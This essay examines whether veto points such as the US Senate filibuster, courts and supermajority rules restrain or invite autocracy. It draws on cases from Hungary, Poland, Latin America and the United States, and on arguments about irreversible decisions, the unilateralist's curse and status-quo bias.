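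The comparison is weak evidence by itself. The United States is the only country in it with four veto players, and it differs from the others in many other respects, such as its weak unions and its history of slavery. Inequality in Australia and Switzerland is much closer to the average than to the American level. American inequality also fell from the 1930s to the 1970s and then rose under nearly the same constitution. Veto points cannot explain that reversal, though they may help explain why Congress responded so little, as Hacker's account of drift suggests.

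Vicki Birchfield and Markus Crepaz (1998) found that the link between veto points and inequality depends on the kind of veto. In their study of 18 rich democracies, inequality tended to be higher where separate institutions, such as two chambers or a president and a legislature, could block each other, and lower where several parties had to govern together. Parties that share a cabinet also share the blame for failure, so they have a reason to compromise, whereas a hostile chamber may gain from the government's failure. With only 18 countries, however, it is hard to separate this effect from that of strong labour parties or proportional representation.

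In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) argue that some limits on majorities make democracy possible while others defeat it. Constitutions should use courts and high thresholds for amendment to protect basic individual rights and the rules that keep elections fair. But whoever wins the most votes should always govern, and a legislative majority should always be able to pass ordinary laws. They count the American filibuster and Electoral College among the limits that defeat democracy. On their view, courts also go too far if they strike down ordinary laws that threaten neither rights nor elections, as the US Supreme Court did with laws on child labour and working hours in the early twentieth century.

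The political scientist Barry Weingast disagrees. He argues that powerful minorities will turn against democracy if losing an election could cost them what they value most, and gives the example of Chilean landowners who feared for their property and supported the 1973 coup. Levitsky and Ziblatt answer that many democracies have removed such protections without collapsing. New Zealand, Denmark, Sweden and Norway abolished their upper chambers, and Finland ended a practice like the filibuster in 1992. All five were among the highest scorers in Freedom House's 2024 ratings of political rights and civil liberties, with 97 to 100 points out of 100.

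These countries show that a democracy can protect rights without a second chamber or a minority veto over ordinary laws. But they were already rich, fairly equal and peaceful when they abolished these institutions, so their experience doesn't show that a country gains by doing so. Levitsky and Ziblatt themselves say that these conditions lower the stakes of politics. All five countries also elect their parliaments by proportional representation, which usually forces parties to share power. The United States would still have a two-party system if it ended the filibuster, so a narrow majority could do more there than in Denmark.

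Their distinction is also harder to apply than it looks. They accept that a minority veto could be justified if it protected fundamental rights or fair elections, but a filibuster reserved for election laws would have blocked both the 2022 and the 2026 voting bills. A court with a written bill of rights can at least consider what a law does, whereas the outcome under a 60-vote rule depends only on how many senators support the law.

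### Why the Senate kept the rule for laws

The Senate ended the 60-vote requirement for most nominations in 2013, under a Democratic majority, and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017, under a Republican one. Both majorities kept it for bills. This is odd if the requirement is meant to protect minorities, because federal judges serve for life while Congress can repeal a law. In *The Waning and Stability of the Filibuster*, Judd and Rothenberg (2024) offer an explanation in which senators care only about policy.

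A simple majority of senators can change how the rules work in practice, so in the model the median senator chooses between simple majority and a supermajority. A proposer then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Only the median senator has to accept it under simple majority, while a supermajority also requires the agreement of a senator further from the proposer, called the pivot.

In an example with invented numbers, policy runs from 0 to 10. The law is now at 1, the proposer wants 10, the median senator wants 5 and the pivot wants 2. The median senator accepts anything closer to 5 than the current law, so under simple majority the proposer can get almost 9. The pivot accepts nothing above 3, so under the 60-vote rule the proposer can get only almost 3. The median senator prefers the result under the 60-vote rule, because 3 is closer to 5 than 9 is.

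Suppose a court's decisions are also at 1 and it has a vacancy. A new judge, however extreme, can shift the court's middle only as far as the next sitting judge, who is at 4.

| Decision | Result under simple majority | Result under the 60-vote rule | What the median senator (5) prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law | almost 9 | almost 3 | 60 votes |
| A judge | 4 | almost 3 | Simple majority |

The sitting judges already restrain the proposer, so the pivot's veto only prevents a change the median senator wants. Judd and Rothenberg prove that under the same political conditions the Senate may combine a simple majority for judges with a supermajority for laws, but never the reverse. They also find that this combination becomes more likely as senators move further apart, which fits the timing of the changes.

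The model was built to explain a known pattern, so its fit with that pattern is weak evidence for it. It also covers only one vacancy at a time. From 2017 to 2020 the Senate confirmed three Supreme Court justices with fewer than 60 votes each, and together they shifted the court enough to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling, in 2022. A median senator who looked several vacancies ahead might have wanted to keep the 60-vote threshold.

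If the model is broadly right, though, the minority's veto over laws exists because it suits senators in the middle, who can use it to hold back their own party and end it when it stops being useful to them. That makes it a much less secure protection than a constitutional right, which the majority cannot remove by itself.

### Fifty-six seats

The elections of November 2026 made this a practical concern. Democrats gained nine Senate seats, according to NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026), and will hold 56 from January 2027. Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026) notes that this is their largest majority since 2009 but four votes short of ending a filibuster. They can confirm nominees and pass some budget bills without Republicans. They could also abolish the filibuster by simple majority. They would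 need 51 votes, because a Republican vice president would break a tie, so they could lose five of their own.

On December 1 Democratic senators re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had called the filibuster anti-democratic. The secret ballot went 38 to 12, according to three unnamed people cited in WPXI's *The Latest*, an Associated Press live report. The two men also differed over age, style and the party's direction, so the vote was not a referendum on the filibuster. Schumer voted to weaken the filibuster in 2022 but has not committed himself since the election. He told reporters that the caucus would begin discussing it "very soon" (Stella, 2026, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*).

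Supporters of ending or weakening the Senate's 60-vote rule argue that 41 senators should not be able to block a higher minimum wage or limits on money in politics. The New Republic's *Why I'm Nervous as Hell That the Democrats Are Going to Screw This Up* argues that Democrats are unlikely to find four Republicans for any major bill, because whoever supplied the last vote would face a well-funded challenger in the next primary. If so, the rule will lead to inaction more often than compromise.

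Opponents of ending the filibuster expect to be in the minority again. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat who once wanted to scrap it, now defends it. *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate* (Phillips, 2026) quotes his warning that without it Republicans could change the entire country "with a simple majority vote". President Trump spent much of 2026 pressing Republican senators to end the filibuster and pass the SAVE America Act, but their leader, John Thune, repeatedly said he did not have the votes, according to *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026). The rule therefore still protects Democrats partly because Republicans declined to abolish it.

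Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Democrats lack the votes to override him, so ending the filibuster now would produce few laws. Some Democrats conclude that they should wait until they also hold the presidency. The New Republic's *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster* argues that they should act now because the change would look less like a power grab while a Republican is president. A better reason, which Buchanan and Tullock would recognize, is that nobody yet knows who will control the government in 2029, so senators who choose a rule now have more reason to pick one they could live with whether or not their party is in power.

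Several proposals would change the filibuster without ending it. Van Hollen suggested in Truthout's *Van Hollen Says Democrats Must Pursue Filibuster Reform to Raise Minimum Wage* that senators who want to block a bill should have to stand and speak the whole time. This would favour minorities that feel strongly over those that merely object, but the southern senators who filibustered the Civil Rights Act in 1964 also felt strongly. The New York *Daily News*, according to The Week's *Are Democrats ready to kill the filibuster?*, wants to strengthen the filibuster by restoring the old threshold of 67 votes.

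The most detailed plan comes from Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican who is retiring in January. Their plan, described in *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to “Save the Senate”* (2026), keeps the cloture vote before a bill's final passage but ends it for nominations, amendments and the motion to take up a bill. Bipartisan bills that have cleared a committee could pass by simple majority. A minority party could still block bills that none of its members support, but a few senators could no longer stop a bill with real backing in both parties. The plan needs 67 votes, according to Mesa, so 34 senators can block it.

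## Do veto points restrain autocrats or invite them?

Senators quarrel over the filibuster mainly because of the laws it stops, but Madison also wanted vetoes to protect the constitution itself, by letting each branch resist attempts by the others to take over its powers. Defenders conclude that a leader who wants unlimited power will fail where enough other people can refuse. Critics think vetoes can help bring such a leader to power. When a government cannot act, voters may turn to someone who promises to ignore the rules, and presidents who cannot pass laws find ways to govern without legislation.

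### Thirty populist governments

In *Populism's Threat to Democracy*, the political scientist Kurt Weyland (2020) compared 30 populist governments in Latin America and Europe. He defines populists as leaders who rely on a large personal following instead of an organized party. Such leaders want to escape checks, so their record shows how well checks work. Six of the 30 governments ended democracy: those of Alberto Fujimori in Peru, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Evo Morales in Bolivia, Rafael Correa in Ecuador, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. *Why Democracy Survives Populism* (Weyland 2024) extended the count to 40 governments, of which seven ended democracy. Other researchers put the share of populist governments that end democracy closer to a quarter.

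Weyland argues that democracy fell only where weak institutions coincided with an event that gave the leader overwhelming support. The event was an economic collapse, a guerrilla war, or a windfall from oil and gas. Institutions were weak where a single party could legally rewrite the rules, as in some parliamentary systems, or where presidents broke the rules and nobody could punish them, as in parts of Latin America. Fujimori faced both hyperinflation and a guerrilla war, and 80% to 85% of Peruvians approved when he closed Congress and the courts in 1992. Chávez seemed likely to lose a recall vote in 2003, but he stalled until rising oil prices paid for new social programmes, then won the vote in 2004.

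In Europe, coalition partners did much to restrain would-be autocrats. Silvio Berlusconi's party never won a majority in Italy, so he relied on allies, who loaded his constitutional reform with their own demands. Voters then rejected the reform in a referendum. In Slovakia, Vladimír Mečiar had aims like Orbán's and the constitution was also easy to change, but he depended on unreliable partners, and voters removed him in 1998.

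Weyland built his explanation from the same 30 cases it explains, and the three routes to autocracy he describes rest on three, one and two governments respectively. Some of his coding is also debatable. He records no economic crisis for Greece under Alexis Tsipras, who took office in 2015, although the Greek economy had shrunk by about a quarter since 2008. Reviewing Weyland's later book in *Populism and Democracy*, Carrión accepts that populist victories do not always end democracy but expects the argument over who counts as a populist to continue. That argument affects the numbers because including mild populists makes populism look safer.

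A more serious limit is that the study begins when the populist takes office, so it can show that vetoes help to contain such leaders in power but not whether deadlock helped to elect them.

### Hungary and the two-thirds majority

In 2010 Hungary had a single-chamber parliament, which chose the largely ceremonial president. A two-thirds vote in parliament could change any part of the constitution. The economy had shrunk by 6.6% in 2009, which discredited the governing Socialists. Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won 68% of the seats with 52.7% of the vote.

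Other checks existed, but the same two-thirds could abolish them. Since 1995 the constitution had required a four-fifths vote on how to draft a new one, and Fidesz repealed that rule with its two-thirds. In October 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay. Fidesz took away the court's power to review most budget and tax laws, then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new seats. In April 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution that no opposition party supported. The court, the president and the supermajority rule together stopped only majorities smaller than two-thirds, even though they look like three veto points.

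| Election | Winner | Share of the vote | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52.7% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 71% |

The threshold did constrain Fidesz when the party fell just short of it. Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in 2015, and the next year its constitutional amendment against resettling asylum seekers failed by two votes. Jobbik, a far-right rival, shared the aim but withheld its support. By then, Fidesz had already rewritten the most important rules.

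Orbán lost power in April 2026 to Tisza, a centre-right party led by Péter Magyar. Turnout reached a record 79.56%, and Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). International observers, in OSCE PA's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026), found that government messaging and the removal of spending limits had greatly helped the ruling party. Hungary under Orbán fits what political scientists call competitive authoritarianism, in which elections are real but unfair. Voters removed him, rather than any veto point, and the electoral system that Fidesz had designed to enlarge the winner's lead enlarged Tisza's.

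### Deadlock between two elected powers

The political scientist Juan Linz argued in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990) that separating powers can itself endanger democracy. Voters elect both the president and the legislature, so each can claim to speak for the people, and when they disagree no democratic principle settles which should give way. A parliament can replace a failing prime minister within days, but a president serves a fixed term. The longer the deadlock lasts, the more tempting it becomes for one side, or the army, to end it by force.

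In Chile, Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970 with 36.6% of the vote and faced a hostile Congress. In August 1973 the lower house accused him of breaking the constitution. The army overthrew him three weeks later. In Peru, Fujimori's party held only 32 of the 180 seats in the lower house when he closed Congress. But Congress had given him wide powers to legislate by decree the year before, so he was less constrained than he claimed.

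Ecuador fits the claim about voters best. Protests had driven out three presidents in the decade before Correa's election in 2006, and he ran no candidates for Congress, which he attacked as corrupt. The electoral authorities then dismissed 57 of the 100 deputies, and 82% of voters approved an assembly to write a new constitution. Hungary fits the claim badly because its government had few vetoes to contend with before 2010, and a recession and scandals helped Orbán more than deadlock did.

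Adam Przeworski and colleagues (1996) estimated that a presidential democracy could expect to last about 21 years and a parliamentary one about 73. But José Antonio Cheibub (2007) found that most of the difference arises because presidential systems are common in countries with a history of military rule, where democracies of every kind break down more often. He also found that democracy was no more likely to collapse under presidents who lacked a legislative majority, which is direct evidence against Linz's mechanism.

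Linz knew that the United States was the great exception, and he thought its loose, undisciplined parties were part of the reason. American parties have become much more disciplined since 1990, so his explanation is now less reassuring.

### Presidents who act alone

Deadlock can strengthen a president without any break in the constitutional order. William Howell's *Power without Persuasion* (2003) explains that a president who issues an order moves first, and opponents must then pass a law to reverse it. Because the president can veto that law, they usually need two-thirds of both chambers, so the obstacles that stop bills also protect the president's orders.

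Suppose a regulation's strictness runs from 0 to 10 and now stands at 4. The president wants 9, the middle senator wants 5, and the House is divided in the same way. Forty-one senators want 3 or less, so they filibuster any bill to raise the figure, and it stays at 4. If the president has the legal power to set the figure by order, he can choose 7. Congress could reverse the order only by overriding his veto, which takes 67 votes in the Senate. If the sixty-seventh senator, counting from the least strict, wants 7, the attempt fails. The president gets most of the increase he wanted, although Congress would not have passed any.

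Outside the Beltway's *Gridlock is not a Feature, it is a Bug* applies the bypass argument to governments, arguing that when Congress stops, governing shifts to presidents and judges. Its example is the programme known as DACA. In December 2010 a bill to give legal status to immigrants who had arrived as children won 55 votes in the Senate, five too few to end debate. In 2012 the Obama administration let many of them stay and work without a new law. President Trump tried to end the programme by order in 2017, but the Supreme Court stopped him in 2020 because his administration had not justified the decision properly. The filibuster had moved the choice from 535 legislators to one president, and then to nine judges, without preserving the status quo.

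The law on emergency powers shows the same effect, because giving the president a veto over Congress's decision to end an emergency weakened Congress as a check. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot make binding decisions this way, and Congress then changed the procedure so that the president could veto the result. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell well short of two-thirds.

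Studies of whether gridlock leads presidents to act alone reach different answers depending on what they count. Howell found that presidents issued more important orders when the majorities in Congress were small and divided, but fewer when the other party controlled Congress. Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower (2016) studied executive orders from 1905 to 2013. Before the mid-1940s, when Congress had few staff and little capacity to supervise the executive, presidents issued more orders when they faced an opposed Congress. After that, they issued fewer orders when Congress opposed them.

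Aaron Kaufman and Jon Rogowski (2024) also counted less visible instruments, such as memoranda. They found that presidents facing an opposed Congress switch to these and issue more directives in total than presidents do under unified government. All of these counts treat a minor order much the same as one that reshapes trade or immigration. Taken together, they suggest that a weak Congress invites unilateral action more than a hostile one does.

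Evidence that gridlock makes voters want a strongman is thinner. A November 2026 opinion piece in the Santa Barbara Independent blames the filibuster for feeding movements that want "a king-like leader", and many critics assume something similar. But in survey experiments, Andrew Reeves and Rogowski found that Americans tend to think less of a president who achieves a policy alone than of one who goes through Congress. Howell and Terry Moe nonetheless see ineffective government as a main source of populism. In *Relic* (2016) they propose letting presidents send bills to Congress for a prompt yes-or-no vote by simple majority, which would give presidents more power over legislation and so less reason to act without it. The proposal assumes that a president who wins such votes will leave other powers alone.

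### Vetoes that outlast the autocrat

An autocrat who expects to lose power can leave loyal people in posts that carry a veto. Levitsky and Ziblatt give several examples. In Chile's first election after military rule, in 1989, a centre-left coalition won 55% of the vote and most of the elected Senate seats, but nine senators appointed by the outgoing regime gave that regime's allies the majority. In Thailand in 2023, a coalition with 312 of the 500 elected seats could not choose the prime minister, because 250 senators picked by the military also had a vote.

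Poland's case is less crude, since voters elected the president, who holds the veto. The Law and Justice party (PiS) governed from 2015 to 2023. In its first months it filled seats on the Constitutional Tribunal that the previous parliament had already filled, and in 2017 it let parliament choose most members of the council that nominates judges. European courts later ruled that this council was not independent, which cast doubt on the appointments of thousands of judges.

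In October 2023 opposition parties led by Donald Tusk won 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. Overriding a veto by President Andrzej Duda, who came from PiS, could take 276 votes. In 2024 parliament passed a law to let judges elect the council again, but Duda sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it. He later did the same with two laws to reform the Tribunal, so the judges whose positions were at stake would rule on them. His successor Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, won the 2025 election with 50.9% of the vote. Nawrocki refused to promote 46 judges that November and vetoed a new bill on the council in February 2026.

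Vetoes can push democrats as well as autocrats into bending rules, and Tusk's government also looked for ways around them. In December 2023 it replaced the heads of public television, which PiS had turned into a party mouthpiece, by using its rights as the company's owner instead of waiting for a law. Duda vetoed the broadcaster's extra funding, and the government put the company into liquidation to keep control of it. The justice minister also removed the national prosecutor by declaring his appointment invalid, because dismissing him in the usual way required Duda's consent. Some lawyers who had opposed PiS doubted that these steps were legal.

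Hungary's new government did not need to bend the rules, because Tisza had the two-thirds majority that Tusk lacked. Under proportional representation, its 53.2% of the vote would have given it about 106 seats, 27 short of the number needed to change the constitution. President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had installed in 2024, could send any bill to the Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz majorities had chosen. Magyar complained that Sulyok had never used his position to resist Orbán. KIRO 7's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reports that Magyar's supporters feared Sulyok would now use it against them.

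In July 2026 parliament voted 139 to 6, with Fidesz absent, for a constitutional amendment that ended Sulyok's term. The amendment also restored the court's power over budget laws and returned its judges' retirement age to 70, so four of the 15, including the court's president, had to leave. Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* reports that the amendment cut the number of laws that need a two-thirds vote and abolished the Fiscal Council's veto over the budget. A future government with a bare majority will therefore face fewer of the obstacles Fidesz left behind.

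Human Rights Watch said the changes recalled Fidesz's methods. One change bars anyone who has served 12 years in parliament from standing again, which excludes several leading Fidesz politicians. András Baka, whom Fidesz had removed as chief justice in 2011, defended the amendment. In Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*, he argues that officials like Sulyok were there to keep the old system alive after an election defeat, not to limit the government. Parliament elected Baka president in August. His argument fairly describes how Fidesz filled these posts, but any new government could make the same claim about its predecessor's appointees, and in Hungary nobody outside the governing party could reject it.

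Magyar has promised a new constitution by 2030. In Világgazdaság's *Magyar Péter bejelentette* (2026), he describes a public process of at least a year, supervised by a body above party politics. Sputnik's *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quotes him as saying on December 2 that he expected to publish a bill on the procedure that week. He also wants a referendum, which is valid only if half of all voters cast a valid ballot. Magyar Nemzet's *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* (2026), in a daily long close to Fidesz, notes that this is slightly more than 4 million people, while Tisza won 3.3 million votes in April. Fidesz could defeat the constitution by asking its supporters to stay at home. This veto is crude, but it gives Magyar, unlike Orbán, a reason to write a constitution that some of his opponents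 can accept.

In Poland, PiS never had two-thirds of the seats, so it could not rewrite the constitution, and it lost power after eight years, half as long as Orbán governed Hungary. But Poland has spent three years trying to repair its courts, whereas Hungary removed the main obstacles to repair in three months. I would not generalize from two cases, though slower repair looks less harmful than a longer hold on power.

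### The United States since 2025

Weyland predicted that American democracy would be safe under Trump. He pointed to a constitution that is almost impossible to change, vigilant courts, a divided electorate and Republican politicians who kept their distance from the president. He even thought gridlock was the country's main problem. Trump returned to office in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both chambers of Congress and a much more loyal party.

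Trump signed about 225 executive orders in 2025, more than in his entire first term. His own party controlled Congress, so divided government cannot explain this. The 60-vote rule still blocked most bills, but Trump often acted without asking Congress to pass one. His administration closed the government's foreign aid agency, which existed under a 1998 law, and withheld money that Congress had approved. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration hold back about $4 billion in aid until the authority to spend the money ran out. Republican leaders in Congress, who had the most direct interest in defending its power over spending, mostly accepted these actions.

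Tariffs are the clearest test, because the Constitution gives the power to tax imports to Congress. In February 2025 Trump began imposing tariffs on China, Canada and Mexico under a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. No earlier president had used the law for tariffs. In April he added a tariff of at least 10% on goods from almost every country.

Congress could have ended the emergencies. The Senate voted to end the Canadian one in April, by 51 to 48, and those behind the Canadian, Brazilian and worldwide tariffs in October, with four or five Republicans joining the Democrats each time. House leaders blocked a vote for most of a year with a rule that stopped the days from counting toward the deadline for holding one. In February 2026 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency. Neither chamber came near the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

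The courts did more. A three-judge trade court that included a Trump appointee ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, and an appeals court agreed by 7 to 4 in August. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the 1977 law does not authorize tariffs. Two of the three justices Trump had appointed were in the majority. In March the trade court ordered refunds.

The check worked, but only after importers had paid well over $100 billion, because the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a new 10% tariff under a 1974 law, and a group of states sued over that one too. That law at least limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them, so inaction by Congress now worked against the president instead of for him.

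The courts also stopped Trump from sending the National Guard into Chicago over the governor's objection, at least while that case continued. Lower courts blocked many other orders, though in June 2025 the Supreme Court limited judges' power to block a policy nationwide. American democracy has not ended, as Democrats' victory in the 2026 Senate elections shows, so Weyland's forecast is still correct in its strictest form, but his reasons have held up less well, especially his confidence in Republican politicians.

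### Whose veto it is

The House, the Senate and the courts all had the formal power to stop the tariffs in 2025. The courts differed from the House in how much their members depended on the president. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes had already made Maurer's point about party loyalty in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), and Poland fits it almost perfectly. Duda signed most of the bills PiS sent him, and after 2023 he became the main obstacle to undoing them.

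Party is a good but incomplete guide to whether officials will block a leader. In July 2017 Duda vetoed two of three PiS laws on the courts after large protests, although in December he signed revised versions that did much the same. In 2021, when he could not stand for president again, he vetoed a media bill aimed at an American-owned television channel. Of the five Republican senators who voted to end the Brazilian emergency, two were about to retire. In December 2025 Indiana's Republican-controlled senate voted 31 to 19 against a new map of congressional districts that Trump had demanded, despite his threat to back challengers to those who refused. Federal judges have the least to fear from a president because they serve for life.

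The number of vetoes still matters if their holders decide independently. Suppose each holder has a 20% chance of resisting a power grab. The chance that at least one resists is about 49% with three independent holders and 67% with five. If they all answer to the same party leader, the chance stays near 20% however many there are. Multiple vetoes protect a constitution best when their holders reach office in different ways and at different times, as Madison wanted, and when no single election can replace them all.

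The number of vetoes therefore matters less than who holds them. When Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027, they will gain one of the existing American vetoes without adding a new one. Trump's nominees will then need some Democratic votes, but ending another emergency over his veto would still take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

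## Decisions that cannot be undone

The Supreme Court's veto of President Trump's emergency tariffs came about a year after he imposed them. It still had value because a court can order a government to pay money back, but it cannot bring back an extinct species. American judges apply this distinction when they decide whether to freeze a policy during a lawsuit. They usually do so only if the policy would otherwise cause irreparable harm, and losing money seldom counts as irreparable.

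Defenders of veto points have an argument about irreversible decisions that works even if most proposals are good. A step that cannot be undone may be worth delaying even when it looks worthwhile on balance.

### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers wild land that someone wants to develop. Nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the land in its natural state. Because building cannot be undone, the owner can use what he learns later only if he waits. Economists call this extra value of waiting quasi-option value, and an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves it out. It exists even for an owner who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average result. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result, also in 1974.

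Suppose an irreversible step has a 0.6 probability of a gain of 10 and a 0.4 probability of a loss of 12. Taking it now is worth 1.2 on average, so it passes a simple cost–benefit test. Now suppose the decision-maker can learn within a year which outcome to expect, and that a year's delay shrinks the value of either outcome by a tenth. They will then act only after good news, for a gain of 9, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 on average. Waiting reduces the expected gain by 0.6 but avoids an expected loss of 4.8, and it remains the better choice until the probability of success reaches about 92%.

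| Choice | If a bad outcome is permanent | If the owner can reverse it at a total loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Wait a year, then act only on good news | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 |

When mistakes are easy to correct, acting now is slightly better than waiting. The two choices are equally good when the loss from reversing a mistake is 1.5, and waiting is better when the loss is larger. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when a step can be reversed.

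Refusing permanently is the worst choice in both columns. The argument therefore supports a veto that postpones a decision, as Frances Kelsey's requests for more evidence on thalidomide did, but not a veto whose holder will still refuse when the news is good.

Economists measure the gain from waiting in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) shows how they relate. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who will wait regardless. In this example it is 4.32, the difference between 5.4 and the 1.08 that the step would be worth a year later if the owner had learned nothing. The measure that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized for business investment is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 4.2. The decision should depend on this net figure because it also counts the loss from delay.

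The argument for waiting depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A town that builds a sea wall cannot get its money back if the sea rises less than the town feared. The value of waiting can therefore count against a protective measure, and a regulator has to compare the risk of irreversible damage with the risk of irreversible spending.

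The law professor Cass Sunstein has turned the idea into a rule for regulators. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes that regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while regulators learn more, and finds the idea implicit in the National Environmental Policy Act, the federal law on which California modelled CEQA. But when a review lasts as long as the one for Oakland's harbour, the premium can exceed the value of the option.

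### When anyone can act alone

Waiting is simple if one person controls an irreversible step, but often several people could each take it and none can stop the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why the step then happens too often. Suppose that five laboratories could each release an engineered insect, and that the release would do more harm than good. All five want the best for everyone, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, does not require anyone to be selfish, and it gets worse as more laboratories become able to release the insect.

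In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin brought wild rabbits to Australia, as many other people could have done. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits spread over much of the continent and ruined farmland. In 1950 the government released a virus that killed most of them, but the survivors bred, and Australia still has wild rabbits.

The curse also works in reverse, when any one of five people can block a step. If the step is good and each person has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 41% chance that someone blocks it. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many of those vetoes serve national interests, but some may reflect an honest misjudgement that the other four did not share.

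| Votes needed, out of five | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step fails |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting cuts both errors to under 1%, because three of the five reviewers would have to make the same mistake. If harmful and good steps are equally common, requiring a fourth vote is worthwhile only when a harmful step does more than nine times as much damage as a good one does good, and requiring a fifth only when it does more than 729 times as much. An engineered virus that could kill millions might justify requiring all five votes, but a student housing project does not justify requiring four. These figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently.

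People who cannot hold a vote can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. The winner of an auction has often overestimated the prize, so sensible bidders lower their bids. Likewise, someone about to act alone should remember that he will make a difference only if everyone else judged the step less favourably. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that in their model two people should each act only if their estimate of the benefit exceeds about half the size of a typical error, and four people only if it exceeds the full size. A lone objector who shares the others' goals should make the opposite correction, since his objection makes a difference only if everyone else judged the step more favourably.

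In 1974, American biologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, until they had discussed the dangers. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

History also offers reasons to doubt the remedy. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. If Daniel Ellsberg had imagined a vote among the officials who could read the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that he leaked in 1971, he would have kept quiet. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, starts from this concession. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier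 societies may have been so deferential that a little more boldness helped them.

Examples alone can't settle this dispute, but the type of act seems to matter. A leak can inform the people who hold vetoes, as Edward Snowden's did, while releasing an organism that spreads by itself takes the decision away from them. The unilateralist's curse also describes American lawmaking poorly, because no one there can act alone and many can block. The more likely error is that someone blocks a good law.

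### Is the preference for the status quo reasoned?

People often favour an option because it is the one they already have. This psychological bias is separate from the status-quo bias of decision rules. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite a survey of Californian electricity customers who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had reliable service, 60% chose to keep it and 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58% chose to keep it and 6% preferred the reliable service.

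Their test for this habit applies to anything that can be raised or lowered. Someone who thinks that either change would be bad has to explain why the present level is the best one. For example, a defender of the Senate's threshold for ending debate who opposes both 55 votes and 65 needs a reason for 60, the figure that senators chose in 1975.

There can be good reasons to keep things as they are. The change itself may do more harm than good, which is why Americans may be sensible to keep their miles and pounds. The possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains. Or a process of selection may have brought the current level close to the best one, as evolution has probably done for the size of the human heart. Maurer's belief that the internal rules of Congress evolved to a useful level of resistance is an argument of this last kind. But the parties have moved far apart since 1975,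 and a rule that suited the old conditions may not suit the new ones, a weakness Bostrom and Ord find in many such arguments.

They also propose a double version of the test. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and a safe treatment would exactly offset it. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, so it is hard to see why the treatment would have been a bad idea even without the original poison.

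The status quo can mean the present level of something or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The two meanings differ when Congress leaves the minimum wage alone and inflation erodes its value, so a senator who blocks an increase and claims to be keeping things as they are has to say which meaning he intends.

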